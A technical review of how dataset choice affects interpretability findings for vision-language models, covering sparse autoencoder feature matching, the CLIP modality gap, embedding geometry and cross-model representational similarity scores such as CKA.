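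*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, compares how the seed and the training dataset affect feature matching in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It counts a direction as matched if the similarity to its closest counterpart exceeds a fixed threshold.

| What differed | Matched directions |
|---|---|
| Seed, 3,072 directions | 71% to 83% |
| Seed, 6,144 directions | 66% to 71% |
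| Seed, 12,288 directions | 55% to 56% |
| Training dataset, five pairs | 6% to 29% |

The lowest figure, 6%, is for the pair of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and RedPajama, a broad collection of text. But even RedPajama and The Pile, which are both broad, shared only 29%, well below the lowest figure for a change of seed. In this model, the dataset matters more than the seed. It is not yet known whether the same is true of image-text models, but a researcher could find out using the SAEs that Jacquier and colleagues trained with three seeds on each of two image collections.

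### Whether equal performance implies equal concepts

Ghosh and colleagues tested in language models whether dictionaries that reconstruct embeddings equally well contain much the same concepts. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's early in training. For one SAE with a sparsity penalty, a score of how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million.

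The directions took much longer to converge. Each SAE direction has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers matched each set of vectors separately. They called a direction shared if both matchings picked the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2:

| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Same partner, sparsity penalty | Shared, sparsity penalty |
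|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.61% | 2.20% | 76.15% | 28.42% |
| 25 million | 80.15% | 16.94% | 83.06% | 41.13% |
| 50 million | 83.47% | 28.86% | 85.28% | 47.26% |

Having the same partner is a weak form of agreement. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the direction from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference run responded to mathematical expressions and code. Only the example with a similarity above 0.8 had the same meaning in both runs.

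The shared percentages should also be compared with a seed baseline. If two reference SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their directions, as in Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAE, then 28.86% would be close to the maximum. However, two of the three example pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same seed. A shared seed would make the agreement higher than it would be between independent runs.

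Ghosh and colleagues proved that the directions from two runs will agree, given enough data, under four conditions. The runs must have the same training objective and data distribution, the training samples must be representative, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its directions. A comparison between COCO and another dataset breaks the first condition because the data distributions differ. More data from each source would therefore not necessarily make the two dictionaries agree, even if each became perfectly stable.

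When the researchers selected unusually varied data instead of a random sample, automatically written descriptions of directions scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but the dictionary's reconstructions were worse. Higher-scoring descriptions on a new dataset are therefore not evidence that the dictionary represents that dataset better.

Li tested whether matched directions also have the same effect on the model, using DINOv2 and SigLIP with SAEs trained from different seeds on 4,000 COCO images. Li removed one direction's contribution from every patch of an image at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the matched direction from another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

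| Model and layer | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 512 | 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,338 | 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 2,016 | 1,790 |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls, which used random directions, SAEs trained on artificial data or shuffled matches. The matches therefore capture something real. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with high cosine similarity failed, so similar directions do not guarantee similar effects.

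A formula shows why. The squared difference between what two matched directions contribute at the edited layer, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine of the two directions, *ρ* is the cosine of their activations across image patches, and *r* is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If *c* = 0.95, *ρ* = 0.95 and *r* = 1, the difference is 0.195, which is below Li's limit of 0.25. If *ρ* falls to 0.80, the difference rises to 0.48, although the directions are just as similar. In the main test, a rule based on this formula was wrong about whether a pair would pass for at most 1.3% of pairs, and it doesn't require running the later layers.

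The formula implies that, for a given *c* and *ρ*, the smallest possible difference is 1 − (*cρ*)². If *c* is 0.70, as in the invented example, then even with identical activation patterns (*ρ* = 1) the difference is 0.51, twice the limit. Two directions with a similarity of 0.70 are therefore not interchangeable for editing a model.

Li also tried replacing a direction with a combination of directions from the other SAE, in case a single concept had split into several. This barely helped, since among pairs without high cosines, a weighted combination of all the other SAE's directions passed at most 11 times in any of the three settings. Differences in the axes that two dictionaries use for the same plane therefore explain few of these failures. Even when the directions span the same plane, the SAEs may activate them on different patches.

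All of Li's images came from COCO, so the results show how much can change when only the seed differs. A test across datasets would compare a COCO direction with its match from a dictionary trained on the other dataset, and measure the effect of each direction on images from both datasets.

### Replacing the learned dictionary with a word list

Another option is not to learn a dictionary at all. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, after removing near-synonyms. CLIP's text encoder turns each of these into a direction that already has a name. SpLiCE then describes an image by finding a small set of words whose weighted sum is close to the image's embedding:

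$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i$$

*C* contains the word directions, *z* is the image embedding after centring, and *w* contains the weights. Typically, 5 to 20 words have a weight above zero, and a larger *λ* reduces that number.

This avoids two of the ways an ordinary SAE analysis depends on the dataset, because it neither fits the directions to the images under study nor names them from top examples. The "surfboard" direction is the same whether the images come from COCO or a hospital. There is also no random seed, so there is nothing to retrain or match.

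The word list still depends on LAION. It omits many ImageNet animal classes, such as the red-breasted merganser, because their names are too rare or too long. Adding the ImageNet class names to the list improved classification considerably. A dictionary of common web words would probably have similar gaps for medical images.

The method also uses COCO. Because of the modality gap, Bhalla and colleagues subtract COCO's average image embedding from each image embedding before the decomposition. If X-rays have a very different average, every centred X-ray will contain the same leftover vector. Radiology words could then take up much of the weight in every X-ray's decomposition and leave less for what distinguishes one X-ray from another. Repeating the analysis with the new dataset's average would show how much the descriptions depend on this choice.

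Summaries over many images still reflect the dataset as much as the model. SpLiCE associated ImageNet's monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and the researchers found that nearly half of the monarch pictures in the validation set contain purple flowers. This finding is useful for understanding ImageNet, but it does not show that CLIP associates monarchs with lilac flowers in other photographs.

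The descriptions also leave out a lot. Classification accuracy stayed close to that of the original embeddings, but the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those built from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to parts of the embedding that do not carry meaning. It may also happen because the directions for the same object differ somewhat between images and texts, as Lee and colleagues found on COCO. Each concept in SpLiCE has a fixed name, but whether its weight tracks the right images can still change with the dataset, so the checks on reconstruction, examples and non-examples apply here as well.

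## Testing claims about the shape of the embedding space

Some findings concern the whole cloud of embeddings, including its centre, its spread and the distance between images and texts. These measurements need no dictionary, so an SAE can't distort them. But they are averages over a dataset, so a different dataset can change them directly.

The best-known example is the modality gap. Researchers usually measure it as the difference between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

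$$\Delta = \mu_I - \mu_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the embeddings of an image and its text, each scaled to length one. The size of the gap is the length of Δ.

### How the mix of content moves the means

Suppose a share *p*ₖ of the image-text pairs shows content of kind *k*. Each mean is then a weighted sum over the kinds, and so is the gap:

$$\mu_I = \sum_k p_k\,\mu_{I,k}, \qquad \mu_T = \sum_k p_k\,\mu_{T,k}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_k p_k\,(\mu_{I,k} - \mu_{T,k})$$

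The dataset determines the share of each kind of content, so changing the shares moves the mean embeddings even if the model and the typical embedding of each kind stay the same. This table gives an example with two kinds of content and invented numbers.

| Content | Mean image vector | Mean text vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.4) | (0, 0.8) |
| Scanned documents | (−0.3, 0.2) | (−0.3, −0.2) | (0, 0.4) |
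| 90% scenes, 10% documents | (0.42, 0.38) | (0.42, −0.38) | (0, 0.76) |
| 50% scenes, 50% documents | (0.10, 0.30) | (0.10, −0.30) | (0, 0.60) |

The gap shrinks from 0.76 to 0.60 because documents have a smaller gap than scenes. If documents and scenes both had a difference of (0, 0.8), the two means would still change with the mix of content, but the gap would always be 0.8. "The gap is the same for all content" is therefore a stronger claim than "there is a gap", and a second dataset can refute it.

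The spread also depends on the mean. For embeddings of length one, the average squared distance from the mean is 1 − ‖μ‖², and the average cosine between two randomly chosen images is almost exactly ‖μ‖². The gap can be written with such averages too:

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = s_{II} + s_{TT} - 2\,s_{IT}$$

The three terms are the average cosines between two images, between two texts, and between an image and a text. If they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.15 for a varied photograph collection, the gap is 0.84. For a hospital's X-rays and reports, they might be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.25, which gives a gap of 1.05. This gap is larger because the X-rays resemble each other and so do the reports, even though a random image and text are closer together than in the photograph collection.

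### Where the finding came from and what may cause the gap

*Mind the Gap*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), first described the modality gap. They ran 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO's validation set through CLIP and measured a gap of 0.82. They also saw images and texts separate in plots for models of video and medical images, and a similar separation in a model of protein sequences. The 0.82 figure comes only from COCO, but the evidence that a gap exists also comes from these other models, each of which had its own data.

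Liang and colleagues attributed the gap between image and text embeddings to both initialisation and training. An untrained network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and in one untrained image network the average cosine similarity between two images' embeddings was 0.99. The image and text encoders start from different random weights, so they have different cones and a gap exists before training. Training then preserves the gap. In their tests, shifting CLIP's COCO embeddings to close the gap raised the training loss, but lowered it at higher settings of the temperature, which controls how heavily the loss penalises wrong pairs with high similarity.

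Two models were trained on COCO to separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of training. In the ordinary model, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, whose initial gap had been almost entirely removed, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Training can therefore create a gap by itself, but the starting point affects its size.

Later work has proposed other causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists mismatched pairs, insufficient training and captions that omit information, alongside the initial weights and the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the loss, because a gap remained in a simulation designed to eliminate the previously proposed causes.

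In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to an information imbalance. Captions leave out much of what images contain, which limits how closely the encoders can align the two. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with five varying attributes, such as colour and thickness. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap became. When captions named all five, training closed even a large initial gap. They saw the same trend when they trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with full, half or quarter captions.

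A gap that persists under ideal conditions is hard to reconcile with one that closes when captions are complete, and the cause is still being studied, for example in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). All these explanations are about training. Incomplete captions can give a model a gap if they are in its training data, but in a test dataset they only affect the measurement. A larger gap on a test dataset with short captions is therefore not evidence for the information-imbalance explanation.

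### Which results hold on several datasets

Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the gap for the same six models on three datasets. They used embeddings reconstructed by SAEs fitted to LAION, so the values may differ slightly from those for the original embeddings.

| Model | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| CLIP, larger | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
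| OpenCLIP, larger | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

Every model has a clear gap on every dataset, but the size of the gap varies between datasets. OpenCLIP's gap is 37% larger on COCO than on LAION, while SigLIP2's is slightly smaller. The ranking of models by gap size is more consistent. It is identical on LAION and COCO, and on ImageNet only two pairs of models with nearly equal gaps swap places.

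Schrodi and colleagues provide a second comparison, with 21 models trained on differently filtered web data. The gap was larger on ImageNet than on COCO for 18 of them, probably in part because of the texts. ImageNet has no captions, so researchers build texts from class names with fixed wording such as "a photo of a dog". These texts resemble each other more than COCO's captions do, which makes the gap larger by the formula above.

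Schrodi and colleagues found that all 17 models trained on filtered data had a smaller gap than the unfiltered model of the same scale, on both COCO and ImageNet. The effect of filtering also held with an alternative measure, which divides the average distance between matched images and texts by that distance plus the typical distance within each modality. They proposed this measure partly because the difference between means doesn't account for how much of the space a model uses.

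Two other results have support beyond COCO. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings form a narrow cone on both COCO and ImageNet, with average cosine similarities of 0.468 and 0.484. Schrodi and colleagues found that two coordinates are enough to separate images from texts perfectly on both datasets. A stricter test would be to fit the boundary between images and texts on COCO and apply it unchanged to ImageNet.

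The evidence that CLIP's existing gap minimises the training loss is narrower, because it comes from an experiment that Liang and colleagues ran on COCO pairs. A different gap could minimise the loss on other pairs.

### Two off-centre shells

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) studied the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length one. They describe the image and text embeddings as two separate shells, each a tilted ellipsoid that is not centred on the origin. On COCO's validation set, image embeddings lie at an average distance of 7.59 from their mean, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and none lie close to it.

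Thin shells are common in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so many other datasets would probably produce them too. The shells' positions and proportions are more specific to CLIP, but they depend on means and variances that change with the content. Levi and Gilboa saw a similar geometry in a larger CLIP model. They based their statistical analysis on COCO and used ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A only for example images, so they did not repeat the shell measurements on a second dataset.

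They also introduced conformity, which measures how typical an embedding *v* is of a reference set *S*:

$$C(v) = \mathbb{E}_{v_k \in S}\left[\cos(v, v_k)\right]$$

In COCO, conformity is high for common scenes and low for unusual ones. The caption "A picture of some food on a plate" is more typical than one about a calico cat drinking from a tap.

An image's conformity changes with the reference set. Suppose an X-ray has an average cosine of 0.3 with photographs and 0.8 with other X-rays. In a collection with 1% X-rays, its conformity is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.305. In a collection with 90% X-rays, the same embedding has a conformity of 0.75.

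Levi and Gilboa found that an embedding's conformity, its average cosine with the vectors in a reference set, can be estimated from its cosine with the set's mean. On COCO, the correlation between conformity and this estimate was 0.9998. This result should transfer well because it is mostly algebra. If the vectors in the set are scaled to unit length, conformity equals the embedding's cosine with their mean, multiplied by the length of that mean. Levi and Gilboa used the unscaled mean, which gives nearly the same answer when the vectors have similar lengths.

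Their interpretation is less certain to transfer. They predicted that CLIP places themes frequent in its training data close to the mean, and supported this by measuring conformity on COCO. But what is common in COCO may not be common on the web. Scanned documents, for example, could be frequent in CLIP's training data and still have low conformity relative to COCO. Computing the conformity of the same images relative to a LAION sample would show whether the ranking depends on COCO.

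The ImageNet-A examples don't settle the matter either. According to the paper's text, images with high conformity contain less information, but according to the caption under the examples, images with low conformity do.

Levi and Gilboa also suggest that the gap exists because a common image can have an unusual caption, and separate shells let the model place each at a suitable distance from its own mean. When they shifted the image shell towards or away from the origin, the conformity distributions of images and texts matched best near its actual position in CLIP, and the training loss was also lowest near there. Both results are for COCO, which they note only approximates the training set.

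### Whether distances between images are unreliable

CLIP's training compares images with texts but never directly compares two images. Several researchers have therefore argued that its image-to-image distances are poorly calibrated. One common sign is that many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than pairs from different classes. Another is that images are much more similar to each other than to texts.

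Herzog and Wang (2026) argue in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* that these signs are unreliable. They repeated an experiment on a dataset whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". When CLIP searched with an image for others of the same class, it scored 87.1 out of 100, compared with 99.3 when it searched with text. Earlier work had treated such a difference as evidence of a fault, but the image-only models DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored lower than CLIP in the image search, at 81.8 and 84.3.

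The narrow labels are a better explanation. A photograph of a cat on a sofa may resemble a dog on a sofa more than a cat in a garden, and a general-purpose model should represent that resemblance. The search counts such a match as an error because the dataset labels only the animal. A text query or additional examples make clear that the animal is what matters. CLIP classified 84.2% of images correctly with one labelled image per class and 99.7% with 16.

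Herzog and Wang also compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, whose training includes an image-only objective. The two models' similarity distributions on ImageNet were almost identical, so the supposed signs of a fault remained even with that objective. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is a cleaner test of whether these signs indicate a fault than of how the training objective affects the embeddings.

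There is still a case for the opposing view. Herzog and Wang show that image-text similarities for enough texts determine every image-image similarity, but this doesn't guarantee that the image-image similarities are good. Schrodi and colleagues found that some of the coordinates separating images from texts vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. If images differ along a coordinate on which texts are nearly constant, the difference changes an image's similarity to every text by about the same amount. The difference then has little effect on which text matches the image best, so training may constrain it only weakly.

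Earlier researchers also improved image search by converting each image into a text-like embedding. In Herzog and Wang's tests, this raised the average score over 13 datasets by 1.3 to 3.3 points for CLIP and SigLIP. They attribute the gain to a stronger focus on the main object. To check this, they skipped the conversion and kept only the directions along which embeddings of texts containing ImageNet class names vary most. This did better than the conversion in 51 of 52 comparisons. It made results worse in searches for driving scenes with the same weather or time of day, as expected if it discards background information.

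The best evidence for a real weakness in CLIP's image-to-image distances comes from landmark searches. On ROxford, a dataset designed to have unambiguous correct matches, DINOv3 scored 91.4 and a large CLIP model scored 57.1. Narrow labels can't easily explain that difference, although the models' training data may. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly disprove the hypothesis. Overlapping similarities on a narrow dataset are therefore weak evidence of a fault, but CLIP's distances may still be worse than an image-only model's for some tasks.

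### Recomputing the measurements

A transfer test for any of these findings can follow the same steps:

1. Take equal numbers of image-text pairs from COCO and the new dataset, with the same number of captions per image.
2. Compute the mean image vector, the mean text vector, the spread of each and the gap vector.
3. Compute the same quantities on random halves of COCO, keeping all captions of an image in the same half.
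4. Compare the lengths and directions of the gap vectors as well as the positions of the means.
5. For a claim about a fault in the model, run an image-only model on the same images.

The random halves show how much variation to expect from sampling. If σ² is the average squared distance from the mean, the means of two samples of *n* images typically differ by about √(2σ²/*n*). For CLIP on COCO, σ² is 1 − 0.468 = 0.532, so the means of two halves of 2,500 images should differ by about 0.02. A difference of 0.3 between the means of COCO and another dataset would be far too large to come from sampling alone.

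If both datasets have labels for the kinds of content, a researcher can split the movement of a mean into two parts:

$$\mu' - \mu = \sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,\mu_k + \sum_k p'_k\,(\mu'_k - \mu_k)$$

Primed symbols refer to the new dataset. The first sum is the effect of the new mix of kinds, such as more dogs and fewer kitchens. The second is the effect of differences within each kind, such as drawings of dogs instead of photographs. Neither sum reflects a change in the model.

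### Testing a correction on other data

The simplest correction for the gap subtracts the mean image vector from every image embedding and the mean text vector from every text embedding. This necessarily reduces the gap to zero on the data used to compute the means. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) models the remaining difference between matched pairs as random noise.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether subtracting means estimated on LAION also closes the gap between image and text embeddings on other data. For CLIP, it reduced the gap from 0.72 to 0.01 on LAION, but only from 0.81 to 0.35 on COCO and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ImageNet. If the COCO and LAION gap vectors had pointed in the same direction, about 0.09 would have remained on COCO. The remaining gap was larger because the vectors also differ in direction, by up to about 26 degrees.

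The correction still helped slightly. The share of COCO queries with the correct match in first place rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points across the six models, although three improved and three got worse. Accuracy on ImageNet rose for all six, by 2 points on average.

Matching the means also doesn't merge the image and text embeddings. After Dhimoïla and colleagues centred both sets of CLIP embeddings, a linear classifier could no longer tell them apart, but a classifier based on the distance to nearby images was still 99% accurate, so the remaining difference is more structured than uniform noise. Removing the concepts active for only images or only texts closed more of the gap on COCO, but lowered the share of correct first matches by 5 percentage points on average.

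The benefit of subtracting the means depends on the task. If every candidate in a search is an image, the gap lowers all their similarities to a text query by roughly the same amount and barely affects the ranking. In a mixed collection, the gap favours texts over images regardless of content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. CLIP's ranking score was 0.22 with only texts and 0.36 with only screenshots, but 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, because the few remaining texts ranked above the relevant screenshots.

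Subtracting the mean vectors improved mixed search for all five models on all four datasets. With one CLIP model, the score rose from 0.388 to 0.636 on COCO and from 0.354 to 0.406 on OVEN, a collection of questions about pictured things. Li and colleagues estimated the means on training data pooled from several datasets, including the four test datasets, so the result shows that one set of image and document means can serve several known datasets, but not whether they would work on an unfamiliar one. They also used separate means for queries and for longer texts, and gave OVEN its own query mean because its queries are especially short. The mean text vector evidently depends on the style of the text as well as its subject.

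Changing the size of the gap gives similarly mixed results. Liang and colleagues found that a larger gap slightly improved CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, while a smaller gap worked better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also changed the gap on FairFace, a dataset of faces, using a gap direction estimated on COCO. Enlarging the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 made CLIP less likely to assign offensive labels to faces from all seven racial groups, so the COCO direction was useful on a different dataset. But making the gap much smaller or much larger increased some kinds of offensive labels, so researchers would need to check which gap size works best on each new dataset.

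A researcher can test a correction on held-out data from the new dataset by comparing results with no correction, with means estimated on COCO, and with means estimated on a separate part of the new dataset. If the COCO means help nearly as much as the new dataset's means, the correction transfers. If only the new means help, the method transfers but the COCO estimates do not.

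## Testing claims that two models represent data alike

If CLIP and SigLIP arranged photographs in the same way, a direction or correction that works in one would probably have a counterpart in the other. To test this, researchers pass the same inputs through both models and score how closely the relations among the inputs in one model match those in the other. They compare relations rather than individual coordinates because the fifth coordinate of one model has no connection with the fifth coordinate of another. The score depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the two models.

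### Two scores for agreement

The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher subtracts each model's average embedding and then computes the inner product of every pair of inputs. This gives one table per model, *K* and *L*, with a row and a column for each of the *n* inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

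CKA is 1 if the tables match up to a scale factor, so rotating all of one model's embeddings doesn't change it.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the inputs closest to each other. If *S*ₐ(*i*) and *S*ᵦ(*i*) are the sets of *k* inputs closest to input *i* in the two models, the score is their average overlap:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_a(i)\cap S_b(i)|}{k}$$

The invented numbers below show how the two scores can differ. In both models, the first coordinate encodes the type of object and the second encodes its colour, but model A separates types more widely and model B separates colours more widely.

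| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Black dog | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| White dog | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Black car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| White car | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

The inner products of the black dog with the four photographs are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in model A, and 5, −3, 3 and −5 in model B. The other three photographs give the same sums, so CKA is (25 − 9 − 9 + 25) / (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 0.47. The black dog's nearest neighbour is the white dog in model A and the black car in model B, so the neighbour score is 0 for *k* = 1. For *k* = 2, its two nearest neighbours are the white dog and the black car in both models, so the score is 1.

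The dataset matters as much as *k*. If every object in it is black, only the object type varies, and the same two models have a CKA of 1.

### The claim that models are converging

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It reasons that few representations work well for many tasks, so models should become more alike as they get better at many tasks. Among 78 image models compared on 1,000 photographs of places, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other's.

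Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence compares image models with language models trained only on text. Using 1,024 images and captions from WIT, a dataset based on Wikipedia, they compared each image's 10 nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap score rose as the language models got better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. They had also tried CKA, which showed a very weak trend even between models of the same kind. They preferred neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

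A neighbour score of 0.16 should be compared with the expected score for two unrelated models, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed is *k*/(*n* − 1), or 0.01 here. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly with the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs. Two unrelated models whose embeddings spread evenly over 768 coordinates would have a CKA of about 0.43 on 1,024 inputs and 0.07 on 10,000. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so their chance level is lower, but a small X-ray collection could still give a higher CKA than COCO just because it has fewer inputs.

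Searching for the best-matching layers also raises the score. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the maximum. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high value. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole search many times, each time shuffling which caption belongs to which image. They set a threshold τ at a high percentile of the shuffled scores, such as the 95th. A real score *s* above τ becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes zero.

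After this correction, the trend in CKA and similar scores largely disappeared, while neighbour agreement between images and text remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore narrowed the claim to convergence on "shared local neighborhood relationships". However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that corrected CKA still rises with language-model size when researchers prepare the embeddings as Huh and colleagues did. Whether CKA supports convergence therefore depends partly on this preparation step, which most summaries of the debate omit.

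### Whether the comparison holds on other datasets

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether similarities between models carry over from one dataset to another. They used 64 image models and 23 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of flower, aircraft, texture and medical images. On each dataset, they computed CKA for every pair of models, which gives 2,016 values. Then, for each pair of datasets, they computed the correlation between the two lists of values.

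The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The CKA values themselves often changed a lot, especially for pairs of models with a medium average similarity. Both results can be true because a correlation ignores a shift that affects all pairs. Suppose three models had these values:

| Pair of models | CKA on everyday photographs | CKA on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
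| A and B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The correlation is 1, although every value differs between the two datasets. The finding that A is more similar to B than to C therefore transfers, but the CKA of 0.80 between A and B does not. This could happen if X-rays differ from one another mainly in ways that all three models represent differently.

The average correlation is 0.756, well below 1. On average, the similarities between models on one dataset account for about 59% of the variance in their similarities on another. Many pairs of models must therefore become more similar or less similar, relative to other pairs, when the dataset changes.

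The type of training made the largest difference. Correlations were highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between image-text models and supervised models, which learn from labelled classes. Comparisons of CLIP with an ImageNet classifier on COCO are therefore the kind that transfer least reliably to other datasets. Model size seemed to matter less than the type of training, and architecture seemed to matter little.

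Ciernik and colleagues suggest that learning from labels or captions ties a model to the categories in its training data, so its embeddings are less consistent on other categories. But only image-text models had trained on the largest collections, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the type of training from that of the data. Ciernik and colleagues also point out that self-supervised models learn from very different tasks. If this makes some pairs of models much more alike than others, the correlations will be higher even if each pair's similarity is no more stable.

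The aircraft collection and two medical collections had low correlations with almost every other dataset, while collections of varied everyday objects correlated well with each other. The analysis did not single out COCO, but COCO's subject matter is closest to that of the everyday collections. Changing the domain, as the test datasets chosen earlier do, is therefore a demanding test of a claim about two models.

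The link between accuracy and similarity depended on the dataset too. On datasets limited to one subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy also had similar embeddings. On ImageNet this link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Huh and colleagues' summary that strong models are all alike therefore holds better on some datasets than others.

### Larger collections require finer agreement

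Another weakness in the evidence for agreement between images and language is the small size of the collection. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, so a photograph of a sports car may have any other car as its neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a different item whose caption is about the same make, and both are reasonable neighbours.

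In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the 1,024 WIT pairs as queries and enlarged the collection they searched for neighbours.

| Collection | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs from WIT | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs from LAION | 0.001 | 0.008 |

When *k* was kept at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The two models' representations therefore match on which items are broadly similar, but not on which are most similar.

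In the table, the source of the data changes along with the amount, because the queries come from Wikipedia and the 15 million pairs come from the wider web. An intermediate test with one million WIT pairs changed only the amount, and the score for a fixed *k* still fell sharply, so size alone can cause a large drop. The share of the remaining drop that comes from LAION's different content is unknown. Searching LAION samples of 1,000, one million and 15 million items with queries from LAION itself would measure the effect of size alone.

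A larger collection could lower the agreement between any two models, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models from the same modality. With *k* = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, scored lower, but their scores were also fairly stable. Scores for same-modality pairs fell by at most half, while the image-text score fell about fiftyfold.

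Other explanations did not account for the drop either. It remained when the researchers chose the best layers again at each size, used larger models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed ones of about 500 words. The detailed captions did raise the scores. In the largest collections, the researchers had failed to remove near-copies of the query, and these made up many of the remaining matches.

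These numbers can be read more favourably, because chance agreement falls much faster than the score as the collection grows. The image-text score was about 14 times the chance level on 1,024 items and about 12,000 times on 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however large the collection. Both points are right. Together, the large multiple and the low score of 0.008 are strong evidence that the models share some structure but have not converged on the same representation.

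The result also changes the meaning of the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger's neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of a small collection, which is local only in a loose sense. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise describes neighbour agreement as the part of the evidence that remains robust. That description fits the closest 1% of items, but not the closest ten out of a million.

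### Several captions for one image

How a researcher enters COCO's five captions per image can change the result more than the choice of model. Koepke and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 11 generated captions per photograph. When they went from using one caption to using all 11, the neighbour score for *k* = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. In the reverse test, with up to 12 generated images per text, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

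Neither the models nor the broad arrangement of the data had changed. CKA on the same embeddings stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 in the caption test and between 0.63 and 0.66 in the image test. The neighbour score falls because a caption's nearest neighbours are mostly the other captions of the same photograph. The image model has only one embedding for that photograph, so the photograph's neighbours have to be other photographs. Even two models that arranged every scene identically would get a low score.

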